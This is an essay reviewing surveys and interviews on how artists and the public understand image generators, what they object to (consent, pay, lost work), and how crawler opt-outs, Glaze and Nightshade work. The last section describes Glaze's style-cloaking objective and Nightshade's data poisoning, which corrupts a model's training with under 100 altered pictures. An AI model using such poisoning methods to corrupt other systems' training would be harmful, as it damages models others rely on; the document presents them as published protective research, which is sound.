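Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed visitors to a public science evening at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland in autumn 2022, soon after Stable Diffusion came out. They handed out fliers, and 35 people filled in the questionnaire. Ten called themselves artists, and twelve had used an image generator. The questionnaire included a question about how respondents thought such a system works internally.

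Twenty-one of the 35 did not have a strong understanding, and many of them wrote only that the system "generates" images from keywords. Thirteen people described something like a search engine, and eleven said the system mixes or combines existing pictures. These groups overlap because one answer could fall into several categories. An artist aged 33 wrote that the system looks for pictures matching the words "and then combines them to create a final picture". The artists' lawyers put a similar theory in their complaint a few months later. Another participant imagined the program starting from a picture of a vase on a table and replacing the vase with a cat.

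Only eight people had some understanding of how generators work, and only four distinguished training a model from using it to make a picture. That distinction probably matters more to the dispute than the role of noise in the models. Someone who misses it may think a generator looks up artists' pictures every time it runs, and that an artist could stop this by taking her pictures off the web.

Participants who did not call themselves artists also described searching and mixing, so artists are not alone in making this mistake. But the survey is weak evidence of exactly what anyone believed, because one researcher sorted all the answers and a person who wrote "combines images" may have meant it loosely.

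The same people also had worries that did not depend on the search theory. In a shorter paper on the survey, *Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), one participant objects that people type artists' names into prompts to get pictures resembling their work. Another says that artists "already suffer from poor income and low appreciation".

Some people make the opposite mistake and credit the model with too much. Di Lodovico, Torrielli and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Develop Folk Theories of Generative AI Text-to-Image Models?*, interviewed 20 people about Stable Diffusion's outputs and found that they ascribed various "mental states" to it. Someone who thinks this way may more readily believe that a generator learns as an art student does, a mistake that helps the developers.

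### "Stitched corpses"

Zhang and Li (2024), in *Confrontation or Acceptance*, asked more directly about training. In May and June 2024 they interviewed 20 first-year students at a university art college, for about 50 minutes each. Eight students believed that a model copies patches from its training pictures and pastes them into a new one, an idea known as "stitched corpses". According to Zhang and Li, these students strongly opposed AI-generated work because they thought it mechanically pieced together other artists' pictures. The other twelve thought that the model learns patterns and uses them to make something new.

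The second group's view was more accurate, but few of its members could have described diffusion. Sixteen of the 20 students thought that a generator produces a picture directly rather than by removing noise in steps, so at least eight of the twelve in this group must have thought so.

All 20 believed that developers train on artists' work without permission. One student had seen many small add-on models that imitated a particular painter, and said the painter had not given permission.

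If someone explained diffusion correctly to all 20 students, the eight would have to give up the claim that a generator cuts up artists' pictures and sews the pieces together. Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics, whose pieces can be only a few pixels wide, would not support that claim. But none of the 20 would have learned anything about whether the artists had agreed. An objection rests on a mental model if correcting the model would remove the reason for it, and this test separates the two kinds of objection.

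The contrast is less clear than it looks from the numbers. All 20 students believed that developers had used work without permission, which is the main factual premise of the consent complaint, but they did not necessarily all object to it. Zhang and Li found that the students were fairly tolerant about copyright.

The categories also overlap. Four students said that AI and people create in similar ways, although the groups of eight and twelve already account for all 20 students. When discussing creativity, five said that AI offers inspiration by assembling existing styles, and six said that it mechanically assembles patches and is therefore not creative. If these were different people, eleven students described some kind of assembly, although only eight held the patch theory of training.

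Those five and six interviewees also show that people can have similar ideas of how the machine works and still judge it differently. One student found AI inspiring for "combining different chunks in that unexpected way", while another dismissed it as "only copy pasting". Believing that AI makes collages does not seem to be enough to make someone disapprove of it. Disapproval may even lead to the belief, since "stitched corpses" is an insult as well as a theory, and someone who already disliked AI art would have a reason to adopt it. It is impossible to tell from the interviews whether the belief or the disapproval came first.

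Attitudes could also change without students understanding AI tools better. Most students began with a negative view of them, and many became more favourable as they used them. Others became less negative without using the tools much more or learning how they worked. Zhang and Li suggest that these students may have decided resistance was futile.

The eight students are 40% of the sample. Even if Zhang and Li had picked the 20 art students at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 19% and 64%. But they found participants through other participants at a single university, so the sample was not random. They also expected that people hostile to AI would be less willing to take part, and that those who did might sound more positive than they felt. Opposition among the students' classmates may therefore have been stronger.

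### Confident users

Some artists who use image generators misunderstand how they work. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, tested a plain-language tutorial with 17 people, eleven of them visual artists and the rest enthusiasts. Before the tutorial, ten agreed with the statement "I understand the inner working mechanism of GenAI image tools". But five of the 17 thought that a generator searches for online images and combines them, and another five thought that it retrieves results from an existing dataset. At least three of the people who said they understood the tools must therefore have been mistaken about them.

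Experience with image generators did not obviously help participants understand them. Of the five who had used them ten times or more, four gave one of the mistaken explanations, including one with a background in computer science. Typing "dog" and getting a picture of a dog does not show a user how the generator works, since a search engine could do the same.

Some artists have tried to learn how the models work but had trouble with the teaching material. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 105 of 159 artists and hobbyists preferred to learn about image generators from tutorials. Nearly all of the 105 had tried tutorials on technical subjects such as neural networks and diffusion, and about half had found them unhelpful. Many respondents complained about the terminology.

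Liu and colleagues therefore wrote their tutorial without jargon and illustrated it with comic-style pictures. In an early version, people clicked on red dots to read about the sofa and the rug in a living room. Computer-vision experts warned that this made the model seem to reason about one object at a time. The final version explained how a model might form a concept such as "living room" from patterns in many labelled pictures, and why it might ignore some words in a prompt.

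Each participant did four short tasks, two with the tutorial and two without. Sixteen of the 17 said the tutorial helped them understand how a generator makes pictures from text, and 15 said the same about making pictures from other pictures. On a five-point scale, average confusion was 2.33 with the tutorial and 2.68 without it, and average satisfaction was 3.91 with it and 3.36 without.

The changes participants described were mostly about writing prompts. One woman had believed that more detail in a prompt always produced more detail in the picture. After the tutorial, she guessed that the model had ignored her instruction to zoom in because it gave priority to other words. A man who had said that AI would "go around the web to look for pictures of dog" later remarked that too much information could overload it. He may have learned something useful about prompts while still believing that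 the model searches the web.

Liu and colleagues wanted to prompt reflection, not to measure how much people learned. People's reports of their own understanding were also unreliable. One man was supposed to make a picture of a cat and rated himself "not confused" afterward, although his first few pictures had no cat in them.

The study did not measure whether the tutorial changed anyone's objections, but some participants talked about training data. One woman who believed that generators search for and combine online images wanted developers to get artists' permission. She did not want her work "used for AI and not be attributed to it". Two others with the same belief had no concerns, because they were not using the pictures commercially. Since all three shared this mistaken belief, it cannot explain why they disagreed.

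Another participant was unconcerned because they wrongly assumed that developers train their models on open-source images. A correct account of the training data would give this person a reason to object. Those who say that artists would complain less if they knew more tend to overlook people like this, who don't complain because they know too little.

### Judgements after an explanation

Larger studies have asked people for moral or legal judgements after telling them something about how generators work. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, recruited people in the United States for an online exhibition of AI art, with $25 prizes for the ten best pictures. Some participants made pictures, some judged them, and some did both. The final sample was 432 people, about a quarter of them trained in an art-related occupation.

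Participants first read that these models "learn patterns and relationships from a dataset of human-created content". The researchers later asked them who should have the right to display and copy the pictures, and they could name several parties. More than 60% chose the person who had used the generator, and about half chose the artists whose work had trained it. Only a third would give commercial rights to the company that developed the model. Participants rated the artists slightly higher than the users as authors of the pictures.

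About half of these people wanted to give artists rights after reading a description that mentioned learning but not pasting or stored copies. This suggests that people can think artists are owed something for a generator's output without believing that the output is a collage. But everyone read the same description, so the experiment cannot show whether it raised or lowered support for these rights. The phrase "human-created content" may have reminded people of the artists.

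Rights over the output are also different from permission for training. The illustrator with the forty fox pictures might insist that developers ask before using them, but not want a share in a picture of a cat that a stranger generates with the model.

In Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, Ionela Bara, who studies how people experience art, describes an experiment that tested the effect of explaining how an image generator works. She and her colleagues showed 100 people landscapes and portraits that DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants also read a short text explaining that developers train the algorithm on a large dataset of art images and descriptions, including artists' names, and that it can then make new images from prompts.

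The people who read the text found the pictures less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or artistic acclaim from them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people objected to AI art only because they knew too little about it.

Readers of Bara's text learned that the training data contained art and artists' names, and this alone may have changed their judgement. The text hardly explained diffusion. It did not mention noise or weights, or whether a model keeps its training pictures, so the result does not show that understanding diffusion makes people object. The text also did not mention consent, so readers had to decide for themselves whether the artists had agreed.

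Bara writes in the magazine that the text did not affect how attractive people found the pictures, but according to the abstract of the research paper, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, aesthetic appeal also fell in some contexts. If it did, the text may have lowered people's opinion of the pictures more generally.

Bara also ran an experiment in which people quickly sorted pictures and words such as "good" and "bad". She found no strong automatic tendency to see AI art as worse than human art, and concluded that people learn moral resistance over time. That conclusion goes further than her evidence, because she did not follow anyone over time.

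Lamberti, Kim and Lawrence (2026), in *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI*, came close to testing whether objections depend on knowing how the models work. They asked computing students whether it is acceptable to use AI to imitate a living artist's style, showed them a video, and asked again. Only three of the 68 enrolled students took part, and none changed their answer. A sample that small can't rule out that the video would change the minds of about 70% of students. The researchers advise against putting much weight on the answers.

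Another approach is to compare people who already know the technology with people who do not. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI researchers and industry professionals and 212 members of the public in 2025. The survey was mainly about language technologies, but it included a question on whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% of the researchers and professionals.

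Knowledge may explain part of the gap. Self-interest may too, because rules about consent could slow down the professionals' work, as Loakman and Lin point out. The researchers recruited volunteers for both groups through email lists, social media and personal contacts. But even if knowledge explained the whole gap, most of the opposition would remain among people who work on AI for a living.

### An experiment that would separate the objections

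There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers accurately explained to artists how an image generator works and then measured which objections they still had.

The researchers would first ask several hundred artists how they think a generator works and what, if anything, is wrong with it. Half would then read an accurate explanation of training, and the other half a text of the same length about an unrelated machine. The explanation would have to mention that models sometimes memorise pictures, since omitting this would bias it in the generators' favour. Separately, the researchers would tell half of each group that the developer took its training pictures without asking, and the other half that every artist had agreed and been paid. Everyone would then answer separate questions about consent, pay, copying, style imitation and lost work. The researchers would also check whether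 those who read the explanation had understood it.

If an objection rests on the collage claim, it should weaken among people who read the explanation, particularly those who believed the claim at the start. An objection based on consent should change little after the explanation but weaken a lot when people are told that every artist had agreed. The complaint about lost work might persist in either case. To reliably detect a fall in the share of objectors from 80% to 70%, the researchers would need about 300 people with the explanation and 300 without it, whereas Bara had about 50 of each.

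An easier test is to ask artists what would change their minds. Two participants interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* more or less answered this. One said that a generator trained on "a consensual dataset" would be more ethical than one trained on stolen data. This participant compared this to the difference fan artists already recognise between tracing someone's drawing and using a base that its maker has offered to everyone. The two generators could work in exactly the same way. The other participant thought asking for consent would make generators feel "a lot more ethical", but still worried that people would use them to make pictures that demean others.

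## Surveys of what artists object to and what they want

When researchers ask artists what bothers them about image generators, the artists mostly talk about permission, money and work, and very few mention what a model contains. Their hostility varies widely between surveys, depending largely on which artists the researchers reached.

### What 459 artists said in 2023

For *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024), Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues surveyed 459 adults who called themselves artists or worked in the arts. From March 2023 they recruited people through social media, flyers at the University of Vermont, emails to artists' groups and their own contacts. In September they added more people from a panel run by the survey company Qualtrics. Fewer than half of the final sample called themselves professional artists.

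Participants read a short description of AI art, then said how far they agreed with several statements. Eighty per cent agreed that the makers of a model should have to disclose in detail what art they trained it on. Sixty-two per cent saw AI models as a threat to art workers, and 45% saw them as a positive development for art. Twenty-two per cent held both of these views, which is about half of those who saw the models as positive. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein found almost the same proportions among 252 of these artists, whose answers they compared with press coverage.

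An artist can hold any of these opinions without having a view about a model's weights. She may want a list of training images to look for her own, and she may fear for her job because she has seen what generators produce. But Lovato and colleagues wrote the survey's statements, and none mentioned stored copies, so the survey doesn't show how many of these artists believed the collage claim. It also did not ask whether developers should need permission, though the lack of it is artists' most prominent complaint elsewhere.

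It did ask what compensation would be fair if a developer trained a model on their work. The most popular answer, with 106 of the 465 responses, was that the artist did not need to make money from this but did not want commercial companies to either. Another 82 artists would donate their work, 55 wanted a flat fee and 51 wanted a share of the model makers' profit. Only six chose a tax on those who profit from AI art, and 42 were not comfortable with any of the options.

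In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, 133 respondents (29%) turned down payment but objected to someone else profiting. For these artists, it matters whether a company sells access to a model or a university gives it away, even if the two models have identical weights. Lovato and colleagues conclude that half of the respondents did not need payment but cared who profited, but that half includes the 82 donors and 22 people who said only that they did not need to profit. Neither group set any condition.

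The artists were divided over who should own a picture that someone else generates in their recognisable style. They could agree with more than one answer, and 41% agreed that they should own it themselves, 39% that the user should and 27% that the model's makers should. 36% disagreed that they should own it. The members of the public questioned by Lima and colleagues also favoured users and artists over AI companies, although they were judging pictures in a competition, not imitations of their own work. Critics of the artists' lawsuit feared that it would let people own styles, which many artists evidently don't want to do.

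### Familiarity, use and understanding

Lovato and colleagues also looked for respondent characteristics associated with particular answers. They used ordinal logistic regression, a method for ordered answers such as disagree, neutral and agree, which gives an odds ratio for each characteristic. The odds of agreeing are the share of people who agree divided by the share who do not, so a group in which 80% agree has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. An odds ratio of 2 means one group's odds are twice another's, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are equal.

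Artists generally familiar with AI art had about 2.6 times the odds of supporting disclosure. Among artists who had used AI to make art, 56% saw it as a threat to art workers, compared with 69% of non-users (an odds ratio of about 0.57).

The survey questioned everyone only once, so it cannot show whether familiarity with AI shaped artists' opinions or their opinions led them to seek out or avoid it. One side of the dispute could cite the lower worry among artists who have tried a generator as evidence that fears come from ignorance, and the other could cite the stronger support for disclosure among artists who know more about AI art as evidence that ignorance keeps the rest quiet. But an artist who sees little threat is more likely to try a generator, and one who thinks developers built it from stolen work may refuse to use it. Similarly, an artist who is already worried about her pictures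 has a reason to read about AI art. Something else, such as working in a studio where everybody talks about AI, could produce both the familiarity and the opinion.

Familiarity is also a poor measure of understanding. The survey asked people which kinds of AI art they had heard of, and someone can have heard of AI art and still believe that it is made of pasted fragments. Experience using a generator is not much better. In the tutorial study by Liu and colleagues, four of the five most experienced users explained incorrectly how generators work. Lovato and colleagues also offered more technical options, such as deep learning, but few people chose them, and they showed no clear link with support for disclosure.

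The smaller findings need particular caution because the researchers tested around 35 characteristics against each of six questions. With the usual threshold, about ten of these roughly 200 comparisons would look significant by chance. The finding that illustrators were less likely to want disclosure is also based on only nine illustrators.

Artists who had used AI tools were much more likely than non-users to call AI a positive development for art (64% compared with 27%). But they were only slightly less likely to want developers to disclose their training data (78% compared with 83%).

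Following the same artists over time is a better way to study the effect of experience. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, surveyed and interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, though four had dropped out by the end. The painters first resisted AI, then adopted it for practical reasons, often because their peers had, and later became more reflective about it. Even so, this small group's concerns about copyright, authorship and insecure work grew as the tools spread. The generators and the market for illustration also changed greatly over those five years, so experience alone may not explain the changes in attitude.

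### Professional artists and their work

The most hostile answers come from people who make money from pictures. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They found 35 of them through flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 answered a notice that artists in Jiang's network had shared on sites such as Bluesky, Tumblr and Instagram. These 343 had to show a portfolio or other evidence of their profession. Three quarters of the artists surveyed made their living mainly from their art, and most were in the United States.

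Ninety-nine per cent of respondents disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. Eighty-five per cent never used it in their work, although 45% came across AI-generated images at work every day, sometimes because a client had sent one as a starting point. Some had tried the tools early on. One illustrator experimented with Midjourney before its full release and stopped on learning that its makers used art "without permission of the artist". That reason was a fact about the training data, which learning how diffusion works would not have changed. Others stopped because the results weren't good enough.

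Most of the questions concerned the artists' careers:

| Effect of generative AI, according to the artists | Share |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn income | 90% |
| They compete with generative AI | 80% |
| Less job security or fewer stable clients | 75% |
| Disruption to their employment or business | 61% |
| Lower income | 54% |
| Shorter deadlines | 33% |

Bosses and clients were much more divided than the artists. About a third encouraged the use of AI, a third discouraged it and the rest did neither. One illustrator's publishing clients forbade AI, while advertising clients were less strict. Artists in formal employment more often felt pressure to use it, and one artist's boss told employees that their future in the company depended on embracing it.

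Artists also said they are harmed by viewers' suspicion that any picture might now be AI-generated. In response, one artist records most of their work in progress to prove they made it. This harm doesn't depend on copying, because a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures would cause the same suspicion.

Artists can't easily know why a client stopped calling, so these reports need an outside check. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) measured illustrators' activity on Pixiv, an art-sharing site. Illustrators who drew characters from franchises that attracted more AI images, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than others did. Those more exposed to AI also started drawing characters from a wider range of franchises and avoided tags popular with AI images. This pattern supports the claim that artists compete with generators, although uploads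 don't measure income.

In a January 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, a British trade body, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. According to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*, about 600 of the association's 3,000 members replied. The 58% figure does not describe photographers in general, because those who had lost work had more reason to reply. If none of the other 2,400 members had lost any, the share would be about 12%, though it is probably higher.

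### Consent, credit and pay

Interviews are better than surveys at showing what people would accept payment for. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers for about an hour each, recruiting them through personal contacts and the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers. Almost all wanted developers to ask before training on their work, and all wanted to be paid.

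The few who did not think consent was necessary were employees who believed their company owned their work. Others wanted a say but doubted they could refuse their employer. If the only studio offering an illustrator work asks for her permission, she may feel she has little choice, so a signed form would be weak evidence that she agreed freely.

People also wanted consent to expire. A software engineer was fairly comfortable with developers training on his code while the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job. His consent depended on what the models could do, a technical fact he could judge from their outputs. AI tools have improved a lot since those interviews, so his answer may be different now.

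The group disagreed more about credit than about pay. Some wanted credit, while others thought they were not famous enough for it to matter or that it belonged to their employer. Still others wanted to keep their names off the model. One product designer did not want to be associated with pictures that a far-right group might generate with a model trained on his work. Some of these people would therefore object if a developer published a list of every contributing artist.

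All 20 people Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted pay, whereas artists asked for none in half of the answers to Lovato's survey. One likely reason is that all the interviewees earned money from creative work, while many of Lovato's artists did not. The questions also differed, and an artist might like to be paid without thinking an unpaid arrangement is unfair. Many employees thought their salary was enough for the use of work they did in their job, provided the company paid extra if it kept using the work after they left. They were more protective of personal projects, and some would not have found training on those acceptable even if they were paid.

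PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 89.9% of photographers in the association's survey were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning, and 96.1% wanted mandatory labels on AI-generated works. Yet the association belongs to a coalition campaigning for licensing and payment, along with consent, ethical training data and accountability. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* reports that the campaigners say they are demanding fairness, not rejecting technology. The campaign is compatible with the survey results, because a right to sell licences includes the right to refuse. But if a government required developers to pay for training without letting artists refuse, most of these photographers would be paid for a use they were not interested in licensing.

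*Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) found that novice artists were more willing to use AI features if the developers had obtained permission to use the training data and had paid for it. The artists also wanted to see where the data came from.

### Tracing and opt-outs

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* is based on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States in the spring of 2024. The study recruited them through Reddit and Twitter with a notice that invited positive as well as negative attitudes. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Only one made a living mainly from art, so most of them were not defending their own income when they worried about artists losing work.

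One of them was the fan artist who compared unpermitted training with tracing. The comparison describes diffusion poorly, because a tracer follows the lines of one drawing and a generator usually does not. But it works well as a comparison of permissions, because tracing is the same physical act whether or not the person who made the drawing agreed, and the lack of agreement is what makes it wrong.

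One participant came close to the collage claim, having stopped posting pictures online partly to prevent AI from combing through them "to take chunks of it and cut it apart". An accurate explanation of the models would correct the belief that they cut pictures into chunks, but it would not remove the artist's other fear, that a company might use pictures from a blog the artist had forgotten since 2013.

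This artist did not trust opt-outs either, because "You cannot be certain" that a company will respect the choice. Another participant had seen fan-fiction writers ask at the top of their stories not to be scraped, but doubted that this would stop anybody. Their distrust is mainly about how companies behave, and an artist who understood diffusion perfectly would find it just as hard to check whether a company had complied. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) attributes creators' lack of control to three causes: secrecy about datasets, problems in putting opt-outs into practice, and the difficulty of connecting outputs with particular training images, which is the only one that involves what happens inside the model.

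Several participants also minded private experiments much less than commercial use, similar to the artists in Lovato's survey who objected to companies' profits. One blamed an economy that makes artists live off their art, and thought that artists would not fear being replaced if they didn't have to.

The researchers deny that such objections result from technological naivety, but they did not test what the artists knew, and they call for future research on artists' mental models of AI. The interviews support the narrower conclusion that most of what these artists said would still hold if they understood the technology correctly, whether or not they already did.

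### Why the samples disagree

Adobe, which sells AI tools, found much more favorable attitudes toward AI in a survey of about 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan. Its report, *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), classifies only 10% as "deliberate skeptics". The largest group, a "pragmatic middle" of 41%, is open to AI but not fully convinced, and 86% of that group say AI has been positive for their work.

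| People | Attitude to AI | View of training |
|---|---|---|
| 459 artists, 2023 | 45% saw a positive development for art | 80% wanted disclosure |
| 15 queer artists, 2024 | 9 disliked it, 2 liked it | Widespread objection to training without consent |
| 378 professional visual artists, 2025–26 | 99% disliked it | Some refused the tools because of it |
| About 2,000 creatives, 2026 | 10% were "deliberate skeptics" | 92% of the largest group opposed training without consent |

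The surveys in the last two rows took place within months of each other, so the passage of time cannot explain the contrast between them. Earning a living from art doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. In Lovato's survey, 59% of professional artists saw AI as a threat to art workers, compared with 66% of the others. The kind of work probably matters more. Adobe found that 25% of illustrators were sceptical of AI or against it, compared with 13% of graphic designers, and many of the artists Jiang and colleagues quote are illustrators.

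Even so, occupation accounts for only part of the gap. If a quarter of illustrators are hostile to AI, they would have to be about 300 times as likely as the rest to take part in a survey to make up 99% of its respondents. A difference that large is more plausible when artists pass the invitation to one another, because people who shun AI tend to know others who do. One of the illustrators said that art directors blacklist anyone caught using AI, which would also discourage users from taking part. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertising a study of effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong negative views. Their figures are good evidence of what is happening to a large group of working artists, but not of how many artists feel the same way.

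Adobe has the opposite incentive. Its report describes the undecided as "still reachable", as a company might describe potential customers. Even the finding that 92% oppose training without consent doesn't hurt Adobe, because some of the designers whom Kyi and colleagues interviewed preferred tools trained on licensed or public-domain pictures, and gave Adobe's Firefly as an example. Still, the figure shows that people can both find AI useful and object to unpermitted training. Among the users Adobe calls "enthusiastic converts", 68% were concerned about copyright.

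Some artists welcome the tools. In Adobe's survey, the most common uses were finding references and brainstorming. A visual development artist told Kyi and colleagues she believed the makers of a Spider-Verse film had used generative AI to keep hand-drawn lines consistent from frame to frame. She approved because people had chosen the style and left the tedious part to the machine. A graphic designer in Sri Lanka thought writing good prompts was a skill he could sell. In Lovato's survey, 82 artists would have given their work to developers for free, so not all artists refuse consent.

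Some of the queer artists liked generators best when they failed. The fan artist who had made the comparison with tracing enjoyed the "pretty freaky" pictures of the early models because they were unlike anything a human artist would make. The pictures seemed to show a machine struggling to make sense of things. But this artist thought it was bad that generators had since begun to make the kind of work artists make.

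## What technical knowledge changes for artists trying to protect their work

Artists can object to training on their work without permission even if they don't understand how training works, but they may need to understand it to prevent it. Suppose the illustrator with the forty fox pictures believes, like some people at the Finnish science evening, that a generator works like a search engine, so she takes her portfolio offline to stop people imitating her foxes. Clients can no longer find her, but people can still use any model already trained on her pictures.

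Many artists were considering posting less of their work online in the first months of the dispute. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,207 people, 1,156 of them artists, conducted during the development of a protective tool. More than 95% of the artists posted work online. Of those, 53% had cut back or expected to, and 55% of that group thought this would significantly affect their careers. So about three in ten of the artists who posted online were ready to take a serious professional risk. Cutting back may have been sensible, because developers can't easily collect a picture that is no longer online for their next model, but it doesn't affect the models people already have.

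Artists passed the survey around their own groups, so it probably reached more worried people than a random sample would have. Even so, the researchers were surprised that many participants objected less to AI art itself than to the collection of their work without permission or pay. Artists with that objection have several tools to choose from:

| Tool | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
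| robots.txt | Asks crawlers not to download a site's pages | Companies choosing to comply |
| "No AI" tag | Marks work as off limits for training | Developers looking for the tag and respecting it |
| Opt-out registry | Lists work to leave out of future training | Developers checking the list |
| Glaze | Alters a picture so that a model learns the wrong style from it | The imitator training on altered copies |
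| Nightshade | Alters a picture so that it damages a model trained on it | Enough altered pictures reaching the training data |

### Asking developers to stay away

Crawlers are programs that download web pages automatically. A robots.txt file is a text file in which a site's owner asks crawlers to keep out of some or all of the site. Two lines are enough to ask GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, to keep out.

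The owner has to name the right crawlers, though, and even an engineer who fully understands diffusion might not know which they are. OpenAI has another crawler for its search engine and a third that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them. Refusing all crawlers would be simpler, but it would also shut out ordinary search engines, which bring illustrators clients. Google's main crawler serves both search and AI, so an owner who wants to refuse only AI training has to name "Google-Extended". This is a label that Google has agreed to treat as a refusal, not a separate crawler.

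A "no AI" tag is a similar request in a web page's code. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) told artists that the tag made clear they did not permit AI use of their work "regardless of the state of copyright law". *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found the "noai" tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

Registries, such as the one Spawning offered for Stable Diffusion 3.0, collect artists' refusals in one place. Spawning also introduced ai.txt, a file that a developer's program is supposed to read when it downloads a picture. Because LAION's collection consists of links, an artist could still use ai.txt to refuse after LAION had listed her work, provided the developer had not yet downloaded it.

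All these methods rely on the developer's cooperation, and artists distrust opt-outs partly because they doubt developers will cooperate. To test whether AI crawlers comply, Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed them, then recorded visits for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting, and seven obeyed the file, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file but ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed in a separate test.

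Crawlers for small apps complied much less often. The researchers tested 23 that outside companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, and only one read the file and obeyed it. These crawlers fetch a page because somebody asked for it, so they matter less to an artist whose main worry is training.

Among artists in the same study who had not previously heard of robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. They seem to have been too pessimistic about the best-known crawlers, at least at the time. But the experiment could identify only crawlers that gave their names, so it would have missed any that posed as an ordinary visitor's browser. Compliance in 2024 also came too late for the pictures used to train the first Stable Diffusion. OpenAI did not announce its GPTBot crawler until August 2023, so nobody could have refused it by name in 2022.

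A website can also block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a one-click setting that stopped 17 AI crawlers in the researchers' tests. A block is stronger than a request, but this setting covers only the crawlers on Cloudflare's list and works only for sites that use Cloudflare.

A request or a block on one website doesn't protect copies of a picture on other websites. Girdwood (2026) reports in *Pinterest's doubling down on Generative AI threatens to alienate tabletop artists* that Pinterest will train generative models on pictures that users have already uploaded. An artist can opt out, but her work could still be used for training if other people have posted it to their own Pinterest boards.

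### Altering the pictures

Researchers at the University of Chicago took a different approach with Glaze, which they released in March 2023. They designed it against the kind of imitation that Hollie Mengert experienced. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. Let *x* be the picture, *T* a style very different from the artist's, and Ω(*x*, *T*) a version of the same picture that an image model has redone in that style. Let Φ be an encoder like Stable Diffusion's. Glaze looks for the change δ that minimises

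distance(Φ(*x* + δ), Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*))), with |δ| < *p*

where |δ| measures how noticeable the change is to a person and *p* is the most the artist will accept. If *T* is the style of Van Gogh, the illustrator's altered fox still looks like her fox, but its encoded version is closer to that of a Van Gogh fox. A model that trains on many such pictures learns to connect her name with a style that isn't hers.

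The researchers tested this by training models on pictures by 4 living artists and 195 historical ones, then asking artists to judge some of the imitations. Without Glaze, fewer than 5% of the judges considered an artist's style protected. With Glaze, 93% did, and 87% still did when only a quarter of the artist's pictures were altered. The judges also tended to count an imitation as a failure if it was simply a bad picture. That is reasonable for an artist worried about competition, but Mengert, who disliked seeing her name on poor imitations, might not have felt protected.

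Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is aimed at companies that train general models. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes pictures that look normal to people but teach a model the wrong meaning of a word, so that it might produce a cat when asked for a dog. A small number of altered pictures can have an effect because relatively few training pictures concern any one subject. In a collection of 600 million, the word "dragon" appeared in 0.049% of the captions, or about 294,000. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to control what a version of Stable Diffusion produced for a chosen word. The researchers poisoned those models themselves, so the result does not show that any company's model has been spoiled this way.

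Nightshade is meant to be a deterrent. Its lead developer, Shawn Shan, told Keegan (2023) that he could not stop a company from taking an artist's data but could make the data damage its model, which might encourage the company to work with artists instead. An illustrator who uses only Nightshade because a hobbyist is imitating her is therefore using a tool designed for a different problem. According to MediaNama (2024), the makers advised artists to use Glaze on everything they post and treated Nightshade as optional.

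Artists can use these tools without knowing the formula, but they need time and a suitable computer. In 2023 Glaze took about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary processor, so the illustrator's forty foxes would have taken nearly five hours, or 48 minutes with a good graphics card. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* warns that the first installation has to download machine-learning software and models, and asks artists to read about the risks and limitations before they start.

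Researchers have shown that image protections like Glaze can be defeated. The makers of Glaze reply that they always told users it was "not a permanent solution" and that they hope it will give artists some protection while laws catch up. They have also kept updating it. The University of Chicago's *Glaze* website offered version 2.2 in November 2026, and describes changes in version 2.1 as a response to a new attack. But an update can't strengthen the protection on copies of a picture that people have already saved. According to Scientific American, an artist named Zakuga has found some comfort in such tools. That comfort could leave artists worse off if it persuades them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline.

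### Models that already exist

None of these tools removes an artist's work from weights that a developer has already trained. A robots.txt file affects a crawler's next visit, a registry affects the next round of training, and Glaze affects the next copy somebody downloads. The developer can't simply delete the illustrator's foxes from them, because training spread their influence throughout the weights.

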